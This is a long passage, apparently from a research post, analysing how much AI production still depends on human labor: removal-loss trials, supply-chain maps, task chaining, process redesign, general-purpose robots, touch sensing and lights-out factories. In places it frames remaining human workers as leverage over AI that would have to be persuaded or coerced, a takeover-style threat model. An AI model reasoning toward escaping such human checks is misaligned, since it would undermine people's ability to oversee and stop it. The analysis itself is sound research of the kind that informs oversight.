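The uncertainty could last because some essential tasks come up rarely. A technician may look replaceable for years while doing routine work that a robot could do, and then deal with a fault that no robot has encountered.

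The people involved may not know either, because of the unwritten knowledge in chip plants that Lee discusses. Workers who can't fully describe what they do can't say with confidence that a machine has learned all of it. Plant managers who answer a survey honestly could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of the work machines can do.

### Trials without people

The most direct way to reduce the uncertainty would be to withdraw people from a plant, have them wait outside ready to step in, and measure how much output falls. That fall would be the plant's removal loss, at least for as long as the trial lasted. The trial could catch both errors, because it would expose a missing essential task and show what machines can manage when nobody else is there.

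Rare tasks are the main difficulty. If an essential task comes up at random, on average once every *T* years, the chance that a trial lasting *t* years reveals it is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A one-month trial has a 2% chance of revealing a fault that happens on average once every five years, and a year-long trial has only an 18% chance. Trials at many plants are much more likely to reveal it. If a hundred similar plants each ran without people for two months, there would be a 96% chance of the fault occurring at least once. But this works only for random faults. If a component wears out after ten years in every plant, a hundred new plants could all pass the trial and then all fail in the same year.

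If a chip plant ran for a year without its own staff as a trial, it would still receive power, chemicals and spare parts from people elsewhere. The trial would also have to exclude remote operators, or it would show only that nobody needed to be in the building. A failed trial would therefore be good evidence of dependence, but a successful one would be little evidence that the whole supply chain could run without people.

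Counting how often people step in is an easier substitute. OpenAI's figure for longer tasks is one such count, and Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year. These counts overstate dependence when people step in only to save time, and understate it because they leave out tasks that nobody gives to AI.

### A map of the supply chain

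In her debate with Lee, Cotra says she is "craving" a detailed map of AI production. It would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain the current AI population, and which tasks people still do at the chipmaker TSMC or in power generation. She would then track how the human part shrinks.

Such a map would be more useful than a share, even if both used the same data, because dependence on human labor is determined by the essential task that machines do worst, and a share averages that task with all the others. The map would have to record, for each task, whether production can continue without it, whether any machine can do it, how well, and how many such machines are in place.

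Drawing the boundary would be hard. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, objected that the chips and energy that directly support AI are difficult to separate from the rest of the economy, with its mines, logistics and many thousands of components. Any map will also miss tasks that its makers don't know about. Trials could help, since a plant that stops unexpectedly shows where the map is incomplete.

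Cotra and Lee would also draw different conclusions from the same progress in automation. Cotra would take any automation of the chain, by specialized or general machines, as a sign that her forecast is on track. Lee expects specialized robots to spread along with the people who load and repair them. If robotics advanced rapidly but manufacturers made very few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. A rising share of automated work could therefore make him more confident that AI will keep depending on human labor.

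### How many people, and which ones

The number of people AI still needs is easier to grasp than a map and bears more directly on who has power over it. Cotra guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, which Lee didn't dispute. She wants to count the people whose absence would affect the AIs. This differs from the number employed, because payrolls include people who make a plant cheaper or safer to run but whom it could do without.

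Cotra can imagine the number of people needed falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing the physical work and people handling the remaining tasks, as they do in today's most automated factories. Lee doesn't think this is plausible. He lists mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. Somebody has to be near each of these jobs, as at the mine in Chile, and the jobs are scattered all over the world. He doesn't know whether they would take millions of people or hundreds of millions.

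Lee is more likely to be right if there are many sites. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week, so a thousand sites would need more than 4,000 people, and a hundred thousand sites more than 400,000. Cotra's figure of thousands becomes more plausible if most sites can wait a few days for someone to travel there, or if the AIs can do without most of the sites.

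Lee also doubts that AIs would depend on a very small number of people for long. If AIs needed only a thousand bodies in total, he says, they could use humanoids that broke down once a week and constantly repair or replace them. Cotra's scenario avoids this objection because its thousands of people are kept on alongside millions of machines, to do whatever the machines can't.

As the number of people needed for AI production falls, AI can remain just as dependent on people while having fewer of them to persuade or coerce. Skill matters as much as the number, because it determines how many others could step in. If production needs a thousand people who simply follow instructions through an earpiece, almost any healthy adult could replace them, so they would have little bargaining power. If it needs a thousand specialists and only three thousand people in the world have the skill, those three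 thousand could halt production by refusing to work.

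## Redesigning processes so that hard human tasks disappear

A map of the tasks people still do in AI production would describe how plants work now, but engineers can redesign those processes. A task is essential only to a particular way of making something, and another way may not require it.

Suppose the last human job in a data center is replacing failed servers, which means finding the right cables, unplugging them and undoing screws in a cramped space. The owner could automate the task by buying a robot dexterous enough to do the technician's work. The owner could also eliminate the task by installing spare servers at the start and leaving failed ones in place. A third option is to redesign the racks so that servers slide out and reconnect by themselves, which would let a simple lift swap them. Only the first option requires anything like a technician's dexterity. Ports took the third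 approach when they adopted standard containers. A crane can't handle loose sacks and barrels as dockworkers did, but it can easily lift identical steel boxes, although somebody still has to pack them.

If there are several methods of making a product, production stops needing people as soon as any one method works without them:

end of dependence = the earliest, over all methods, of (date when machines can do the method's hardest task + time to build the plants)

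For example, machines might be 30 years away from doing the hardest task in today's chip plants, but only 10 years away from doing the hardest task in a cruder kind of plant that takes 8 years to build. Chip production would then stop depending on people in 18 years, not the 30 we would estimate from the tasks people do in today's plants. AI as a whole would still depend on people until all its other supplies were automated too.

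### Factories rebuilt around electric motors

When American factories switched to electricity, they eliminated an essential task that no machine could do, which was maintaining the shafts and belts that delivered power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. Workers had to shorten the belts as they stretched, lace the ends back together, and refill the oilers above the shafts. A large plant might have thousands of these oilers. A broken shaft stopped a whole room of machines, and sometimes the whole factory.

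Electric motors didn't change this at first. Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with them in 1883, and for years they mostly used large motors to turn the old shafts. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, which eliminated the shafts and the work of lacing belts and filling oilers.

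The energy savings were a minor benefit, because fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. The larger gain came from arranging machines in the order of the work and running cranes overhead, where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarized reports from manufacturers, who often estimated that output had risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same machines, floor space and workers. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to the rest.

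The change took decades. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up less than 5% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s. In North Carolina, factories near hydropower plants were more likely to electrify, which suggests that others were waiting for access to electricity.

Some of the human work also moved instead of disappearing. *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* (Atack and Bateman) shows that purchased electricity ran 36% of factories' motor capacity in 1909 and 64% in 1929. Factories needed fewer people to tend boilers because power companies employed them instead, so the machines still could not run without human labor.

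### Products that snap together

In the 1980s IBM designed a dot-matrix printer, the Proprinter, for machines to assemble. It had as few parts as possible and no fastening screws, springs, pulleys or belts, which made an automated assembly line possible, according to HomeComputerMuseum's *IBM Proprinter 4201*. The parts snapped together, and a plastic screw moved the print head, so nobody had to string a belt.

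Engineers call this approach design for assembly. Teaching slides from MIT suggest asking whether each part moves during use, needs a different material, or has to separate from the others for assembly or repair. If none of these applies, the designer may be able to merge the part with its neighbor, which removes the step of joining them.

A printer that is easy for a robot to assemble is also easy for a person. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular design for assembly 1980s style* (2021) describes a film in which an engineer puts the Proprinter together by hand in a few minutes, without tools. Most of the parts go straight down into place. Robots of the period could also assemble printers. Hartley's *Large‐scale assembly system for printers* (1985) reports on a line of 48 robots that did so at the Japanese company Oki Electric. But the quicker a product is to assemble by hand, the less labor a robot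 saves. If a redesign cuts hand assembly from thirty minutes to three, a robot can save only three minutes of labor per printer instead of thirty.

Redesign can therefore make workers easier to replace even while they keep their jobs. If they all left, a clumsy machine could press the parts together, so the removal loss may fall even though the payroll doesn't change.

Redesigning a product can also move hard work elsewhere instead of eliminating it. A Hackaday reader who recalled designing the Proprinter's screw wrote that some parts arrived at the factory already assembled from smaller ones. Other readers complained that plastic clips are easy to close but hard to open without breaking. A data center built from snap-together machines might not need people to assemble it but still need skilled people to repair it, unless its owner could afford to throw away whatever broke. Throwing away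 broken machines is reasonable for servers but not for lithography machines.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee suggests a similar remedy for clumsy robots. He thinks a large number of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, though someone might have to "redesign all the machines in the world to have bigger knobs". This is a significant concession, because he otherwise treats matching the human hand as one of the main obstacles to self-sufficient AI. The redesign would also require an enormous amount of rebuilding, which the makers of humanoids hope to avoid by designing robots that fit existing workplaces. Some things can't be made bigger, however. An optical fiber has to be thin to work, so a robot that splices fibers needs either precise hands or a precise tool.

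### Steps that go to AI because of their neighbors

In office work, reorganizing tasks can mean giving AI a step that people do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues model a job as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which have to be done. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI try it and check the result, repeating this until the result is good. AI can also do several steps in a row, in what they call a chain, and the worker then checks only the last one. If one check takes *t* units of the worker's time and AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*, then

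expected time for a chain = *t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Adding a step to the chain makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it doesn't add another check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
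| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker should do steps 1 and 2 and AI should do step 3, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three steps as a chain takes only 15.6. The chain succeeds about one time in four, but it still saves time because the worker no longer spends 25 units on step 1. AI does step 2, even though it usually fails at it, because giving that step to a person would break the chain. If the job consisted only of steps 2 and 3, the worker would keep step 2.

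Demirer and colleagues prove that however much better people are at a step, some possible set of neighboring steps would make it cheapest to give that step to AI. The exception is a step at which AI always fails, which no chain could include. In this model, a person checks the end of every chain, so the removal loss stays at 100% however long the chains become. Chaining can greatly reduce the number of steps people do, but something else would have to replace the final check.

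The model also assumes that failed attempts cost nothing beyond the time spent checking them, which is more realistic for a draft report than for a silicon wafer. If each failure in the example ruined material worth 10 units, the chain would cost about 45, and leaving steps 1 and 2 to the worker would be cheaper, at about 37.

The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI can do two of four steps fairly well. The firm chains those two if they are next to each other, but if a harder step separates them, people do all four by hand. An earlier version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples all come before class, so AI can prepare them together. A tutor does the same kinds of work in short bursts between a student's questions, where AI is harder to use.

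Passing work between people creates extra work, because whoever receives it has to find out what has already been done. This is why professors wipe their own blackboards, even though a university could hire someone cheaper to do it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models how firms combine tasks into jobs. It finds that a machine with standardized interfaces splits a job in two, while a machine that only the worker who knows the context can operate may broaden the job.

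To test the chain model, Demirer and colleagues used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, matched to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. The list doesn't give the tasks in order, so they had a language model arrange them. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had recorded in sequence.

In the occupations, AI did tasks in consecutive runs that averaged 1.45 tasks. In the business processes, the average was 1.16 steps. These runs are short, but they are longer on average than the ones Demirer and colleagues got when they shuffled the tasks at random. They also compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or just after. Whether AI did a task two places away made no detectable difference.

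They also tested whether AI does less when the steps it can help with are scattered. It did less in the business processes, even after they accounted for the share of steps AI can help with. They found no clear effect in the occupations, possibly because the language model's guesses about the order of steps were too rough.

Demirer and colleagues emphasize that these results are associations. Neighboring tasks may be alike in ways the data don't capture, so AI might do both simply because it is good at both. The records also cover conversations with a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about work in a mine or a chip plant.

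### Finishing a cluster of tasks

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why automating part of a job may achieve little. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, which may be why employers combine them into one job. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it.

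Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs unfamiliar code at half the usual speed, debugging takes eight hours and AI has saved nothing. At three-quarters of the usual speed, debugging takes 5.3 hours and AI saves 2.7. If AI then takes over debugging too, it saves all eight hours. In Trammell's model, automating the first few tasks in such a cluster has little or no effect on output, partly because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a much larger effect, because people no longer need the practice.

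Giving up one task can make a worker worse at another. In Trammell's example, a programmer who gives up coding gets worse at debugging. Similarly, a radiologist who hands over routine scans might get worse at recognizing a normal one. This effect works against Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, in which workers who give up some tasks do the others better.

A job with strong links between its tasks could therefore look barely automated until shortly before full automation, since people would still be doing tasks that machines could already do. People who kept only the last task might also get worse at it from lack of practice, so machines could overtake them sooner. Trammell adds that if machines learn from one another's experience, automating two jobs would raise output by more than twice as much as automating one.

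### How redesign changes the timing

Redesign can end dependence on human labor sooner, because machines don't have to match human skill at tasks that no longer exist. For physical work, it would probably also make dependence end more gradually. If plants that needed no people had spread through an industry as quickly as electric motors did, they would have produced 5% of its output at the start, 25% after ten years and 78% after thirty. The industry's removal loss would have fallen from 95% to 75% and then to 22%, provided that those plants could get everything they needed without human labor. If even one essential supplier had still relied on people, the loss would have stayed at 100%.

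Fast growth would speed up the switch to redesigned processes, since new plants can use the new design from the start. If chip production doubled every two years, at least seven-eighths of capacity would always be less than six years old. AI companies' demand for chips could therefore make the switch much faster than electrification, even if nobody converted an old plant.

Governments could also easily spot new plants years before they opened, although the buildings alone wouldn't show whether the plants would still need a technician now and then.

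Office work can change much faster, because a firm can lengthen a chain of AI steps without building anything. In an example from Demirer and colleagues with one easy step and one hard step, the firm uses no AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives AI only the easy step, and above that it gives AI both. A small improvement that crosses 0.92 would therefore shift the hard step to AI, while a much larger improvement that stays below 0.92 would not.

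Physical work could change almost as quickly if the new method ran on existing equipment. Suppose engineers found settings that let lithography machines run without an adjustment that only people can make. Chip plants could adopt those settings within weeks, with no visible change outside the plants.

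## General-purpose robots and many gaps closing together

Redesigning a process removes hard tasks from that process alone. A robot that could learn almost any manual job would take over many jobs at once, including some in plants whose owners had never tried to automate anything. So how long people remain essential depends partly on whether each remaining task needs its own invention or one invention could handle them all.

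### Twenty tasks, one cause or many

Suppose people still do twenty essential tasks, and machines master each one at a rate of 10% a year, independently of the rest. A single task then lasts ten years on average. The first of the twenty falls after about six months, because any of them could be first, but the last one takes another ten years after the nineteenth. The average time until machines can do everything is

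10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 36 years

Machines would do half the tasks after about 7 years and nineteen of them after 26.

Now suppose a single advance, also arriving at a rate of 10% a year, settles all twenty. The average wait is then 10 years, and the tasks all fall together. If the advance misses a few tasks, and machines still have to master those separately at the old rate, the wait grows quickly:

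| Tasks the shared advance misses | Average years until machines can do all twenty | Chance of this within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 63% |
| 1 | 15 | 40% |
| 2 | 18.3 | 25% |
| 5 | 24.5 | 6% |
| All twenty | 36 | 0.01% |

The comparison favors the shared advance, since a general-purpose robot is probably harder to build than a machine for any one task. If the advance had less than a 2.8% chance of arriving in any given year, waiting for it would take longer on average than automating the twenty tasks separately.

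If machines can't do the unfinished tasks at all, the removal loss stays at 100% until they can do every task, whether the gaps have separate causes or a shared one. With separate causes, machines do nineteen of the twenty tasks for a decade while AI depends on the few people who can do the last one. If the gaps share a cause, people might still be doing all twenty tasks just a week before machines can do them all. The stage Cotra imagines, in which AI needs only a few thousand people, might then hardly exist.

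### General robots or special machines

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra argues that a shared cause could close many gaps together by comparing physical work with mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with special-purpose software. Later, AI became able to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained models on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Specialized machines have taken over parts of it since the 1700s, and she thinks general-purpose robots will do most of what is left, such as mining, building power plants and repairing other robots.

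This is also her answer to Collier, who doubted that anyone would have much reason to train AI to make every obscure component that chip production needs. With general-purpose robots, no one would need a separate business case for each component.

Lee still expects specialized machines with human helpers to win on cost, partly because of repairs. Nobody will pay for a humanoid, he argues, if a motor in its elbow grinds down after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory. He also doubts that a broad advance would cover everything. Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, he says, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Those remaining cases are like the tasks that the shared advance misses in the table, where missing even two nearly doubles the wait.

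Bolt tightening gives some support to both views. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 38% of mechanical assembly tasks involve inserting and tightening bolts, yet the job remains among the hardest to automate fully. The paper's own robot joins pipes, but a human operator approves each step and takes over by remote control when a part is misaligned or the tool fails. Lee expects this division of labor. But a robot that could handle bolts without supervision would remove a human step from many jobs at once. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since about two-thirds of the people in a test of tightening five bolts with a torque wrench made a mistake.

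### How robot models learn

Most robot models first learn by imitation. An operator steers a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to predict the operator's next movements from camera images and joint positions. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Developers increasingly pool data from robots with different bodies and add videos of people.

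*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that combines all of these. It learns from demonstrations on many kinds of robot, from human video, and from the recorded attempts of earlier models, including some trained by reinforcement learning. Many of those attempts were clumsy or failed, and a model that imitated them would pick up their faults. So Ai and colleagues labeled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and at run time they ask the model for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. With these labels, the model kept getting better at folding laundry as they added progressively lower-quality data, which could make it worse when the labels were left out.

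Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started, because a robot that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) shows that training on other tasks can help. The model it studies at first succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at a set of long simulated tasks. Training only on three other sets of tasks raised the rate to 39%. That gave the model enough successes to learn from, and training on the long tasks then raised the rate to 53%.

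Gaps could close together in this way, since skill at some tasks made others learnable. But the skill carried over unevenly. With a different robot in a different simulator, the success rate rose from 11% to 40% for picking up objects and only from 13% to 17% for aligning blocks.

### Unfamiliar tasks and places

Robots in 2026 did much better in unfamiliar situations than earlier robots. In some tests the task was unfamiliar, as in *Zero-WAM* (2026), where a model that learns from human videos attempted seven simulated tasks that no robot had demonstrated to it. In others, the robot's body or the building was unfamiliar. The company Generalist trained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices and then gave it about an hour of robot data for each task.

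| Model | What was new | Success rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | robot and task, apart from the hour of data | 99% | 64% for its predecessor |
| π0.7 | folding shirts on a robot with no laundry data | 80% | 81% for expert operators steering that robot |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | homes and objects | 56% | 9% without data on human behavior |
| *Zero-WAM* | seven simulated tasks | 47% | 17% for the better of two rivals |
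| Model trained in simulation | another simulator's benchmark | 37% | 5% before training |

GEN-1's result is the most favorable to Cotra. If a new task takes only an hour of data, almost all the effort of automating it goes into the shared model, and a thousand more tasks would need only a thousand hours. One of the tasks was servicing robot vacuum cleaners, which GEN-1 did more than 200 times in a row. But the tasks were simple, and Generalist says others it tried didn't reach 99%.

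Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model. Longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for the model to do from a single instruction, so a person talked the robot through them one step at a time. They then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

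The Figure trial that Salvador reported tested the robot in new places more than on new tasks. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, explains that the model had already trained on tidying, making beds and folding towels elsewhere. The standard was still strict, since an attempt failed if the robot left one toy on the floor or a person had to step in for safety.

Robots that succeed in one setting can also fail in another. *MESA* (2026) tested three older Physical Intelligence models, trained on real robots, in a new simulated environment without further training. Each completed less than 2% of the steps within the tasks. This may reflect the difference between simulation and reality more than the models' abilities, but it still illustrates how narrow a robot's competence can be.

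The best evidence for a shared cause comes from models that were not built specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. In November, the top two models on the index were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general language models that control robots by writing code. They ranked ahead of every dedicated robot model. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

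General intelligence doesn't explain all of this, because both models do far better with robots than their coding and general test scores predict. Playground believes their developers trained them specifically for robot control. Tasks also didn't always improve at the same time. Precision work made no measurable progress in the year to August, while other tasks were advancing, and then improved sharply in the autumn.

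Robots still fail at most hard tasks. On one benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model finishes a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Dedicated robot models also remain competitive. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports that one from Manifold AI leads the RoboDojo benchmark's main simulated ranking with a 36% success rate, ahead of OpenAI and Nvidia.

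### The missing sense of touch

All the robots in the π0.7 experiments have parallel-jaw grippers, two fingers that move together and apart. Factory robots have used such grippers since the 1960s. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that robots won't match human hands without a sense of touch, however much video they learn from.

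He starts from the successes of machine learning with speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit the signal so that a person elsewhere could understand it. For example, telephone companies had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, which we can't yet record, store or replay. Yet companies were relying on video alone. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a plan to train humanoids on first-person video of people, with help from a firm that owns over 100,000 homes.

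A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a film in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

Folding laundry doesn't require this kind of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold a towel by pinching it, with a precision of one to three centimeters, and can see whether its grip is good. So the robots that folded shirts and towels in 2026 don't refute Brooks. GEN-1 comes closer to refuting him, because it packs phones into cases and recovers when a washer slips in its grasp.

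One reader objected that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier made a similar point about driverless cars, which use lidar and radar to make up for their cameras' weaknesses. Brooks replied to the reader that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, not to using other sensors. Figure has since moved in his direction. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. It is still unclear whether such sensors are good enough for fine repair work.

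Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands. Most people can reach into a bag without looking and pick out the right object from several, which nobody can do without touch.

The match experiment supports Brooks's own conclusion better than it supports lasting dependence on people. He is criticizing companies that promise robots as good as human workers, and a robot that took four times as long would fall short of that promise. But it could still keep a power station running. In the earlier example where machines do the last 1% of tasks badly, the removal loss would be only 3% if they were a quarter as productive as people at those tasks. The woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand, though, and a dropped match does no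 damage. Brooks also makes the stronger claim that robots won't learn the tasks at any speed with current methods. If he is right, the removal loss could stay at 100%.

Brooks also objects to walking robots on safety grounds. A robot twice the size needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance, and it can injure anyone nearby when it falls, so he advises people to stay three meters away. This danger could delay humanoids in workplaces full of people, but it wouldn't matter in a plant without people. He expects most so-called humanoids in fifteen years to have wheels and come in many forms for different jobs, which is closer to Lee's view than to Cotra's.

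### What a software update can't fix

Control software, robot hands and the number of robots could each hold back automation, but only the software can improve everywhere at once. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that already works somewhat like this, in which companies with very different robots adapt a general model to their own work and run it over the internet. Physical Intelligence can quickly replace the underlying model, but each company still has to supply data from its own robots, so an improvement wouldn't reach every task automatically.

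Such updates could also work on robots other than humanoids. The robot that folded shirts without any laundry data used a pair of heavy industrial arms, and factories have been installing robot arms for sixty years. If software could give those arms new skills, the machines for some of the remaining tasks might already be in place. Most are bolted to the floor, however, so a person or another machine has to bring them the work.

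Software can't add a finger or a touch sensor. Brooks says no jointed robot finger is yet strong and durable enough for real industrial use. In another post, he lists five things that would have to improve together to produce a useful general-purpose hand, including cheap mechanisms, durable skin and long-lived sensors inside it. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the difficulty is cost, which mass production might reduce, but if not, somebody still has to invent one.

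The third limit is the number of robots. Few of the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025 do productive work. Even a showcase deployment at one car plant has only 40 of Figure's latest model, according to the research firm Sacra. If production doubled every year, it would take more than nine years to reach ten million a year. Lee accepts that such growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but physical machines can't shrink as computer chips did. Brooks guesses that today's machines are at most four times larger than they need to be, which might allow a fourfold drop in price (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

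Durability matters as much as production, because the number of robots in service is roughly yearly production multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. Keeping ten million robots in service takes a million new ones a year if they last ten years, but ten million a year if they last only one year.

Repairs can extend those lifetimes, but they also take work. Suppose a robot runs for 100 hours between breakdowns and a technician needs 10 hours to fix it. If robots do repairs at half the technician's speed, they spend a fifth of their working time repairing one another. At a tenth of the technician's speed, they spend all of it. Better software could greatly reduce the time spent on repairs without any change to the robots' hardware, as long as the fleet had spare parts.

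## Factories that run without people and the jobs that remain

Some factories already run for hours or days with nobody on the production floor. Engineers call them lights-out factories, because robots don't need lighting. The term covers very different arrangements. On an unstaffed shift, machines work through the night on material that people loaded before going home. On an unstaffed floor, nobody works beside the machines at any hour, but people supervise from elsewhere and come in when something breaks. An unstaffed firm would have no people doing any job, including repairs, purchasing and engineering. Unstaffed shifts are fairly common and unstaffed floors are rarer. No unstaffed manufacturer seems to exist, and one would still have to buy its parts and power from companies with employees.

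For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, the Xinhua reporters 武 and 洪 (2026) visited two Chinese "dark factories". At Shenyang Machine Tool, they saw hardly anyone at ten in the evening, while carts delivered workpieces and robot arms clamped them. The plant's AI software raises an alarm if it detects someone smoking, so people evidently do come in. At Guanbaoshan Mining, robots inspect and clean around the ore mills, but production still depends on staff, who run the whole process from a control center two kilometers away.

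### Early plans for unmanned plants

Early plans for "unmanned" factories included people. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing", a study that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported from 1973 to 1976. It proposed a plant that would make about 2,000 different parts around the clock with a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers. The study led to a seven-year research program with a budget of 12 billion yen, then about $57 million.

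Machine shops of the time were already partly automated. At the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, a central computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor looked after them on each shift, in place of about 30 operators working by hand.

In September 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". It expected the plant to produce $70 million worth of goods in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth five years later with 200. Both the workforce and output per worker would double, the latter to $1.5 million. FANUC expected to need less than a tenth of the staff of an ordinary machine factory.

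### Who works in automated plants now

FANUC is still the standard example of unstaffed manufacturing. Hannover Messe's *The last one turns off the lights* reports that FANUC's robot production can run for up to 30 days at a time without staff. That can't apply to everything the company makes, because its *Introduction of Factories* shows people and robots assembling heavy parts together.

Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, which opened in 2024, has 11 production lines and can make more than 10 million phones a year. Its founder, Lei Jun, says in a video quoted by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation of the whole line at 81%. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) mentions some tasks that must fall outside the key processes,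 such as loading components and moving finished phones to the packaging equipment.

Chip plants, or fabs, are highly automated in a different way. In TSMC's Arizona fab, about 700 sealed pods carry silicon wafers between machines on overhead tracks, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). The site also employs around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff. Equipment technicians spend over 90% of their time on the factory floor, according to a TSMC job advertisement (2026). The company's description of its technician program includes many other roles.

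| Plant | What runs without people | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | machining parts, including on nights and weekends; assembling and testing amplifiers for motors | assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside robots |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | most assembly and testing of phones | load components, move finished phones, supervise, maintain machines |
| TSMC, Arizona | moving wafers between machines | maintain and inspect machines, manage spare parts, answer alarms, repair masks, connect new equipment, run the water, gas and power systems, engineer the process |

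Setup and inspection also keep people in other plants. Hannover Messe's article says most "dark" factories are "lights-sparse", with people coming in for maintenance, setup, audits and exceptions. Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023) describes a Philips razor plant in the Netherlands with 128 robots and nine people, who all check quality.

Some jobs exist only because other people are in the building. TSMC X-rays its technicians' belongings to protect its trade secrets, and its emergency team treats medical problems. An empty fab wouldn't need either, though somebody or something would still have to handle fires and chemical spills.

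The most important job left in chip plants is probably preventive maintenance, which means inspecting, cleaning, calibrating and replacing parts before they fail. In the summer of 2025, Korean industry groups surveyed 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automating this work to take 8.23 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* reports that 87.3% named equipment that wasn't designed for automation as a major obstacle. It also reports that companies have so far tried maintenance robots only in isolated pilot projects.

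Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* attributes the delay to equipment design and a lack of common standards rather than technological limits. For example, more than 97% of component logistics isn't designed for robots to handle. SEMI is an industry association that develops standards, so it has some interest in this diagnosis. But redesigning the equipment is a plausible remedy, as it was for the server racks.

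### What rare failures do to an empty plant

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes in unusual detail what happened when a robot took over one of the last manual jobs on a production line. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) work for Neuromeka, a Korean robot maker that makes electric motors in its own factory. Machines already wound the coils and welded the cores, but a skilled worker still soldered three power cables to each motor. The cables bend, the holes vary in position, and the clearance is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters.

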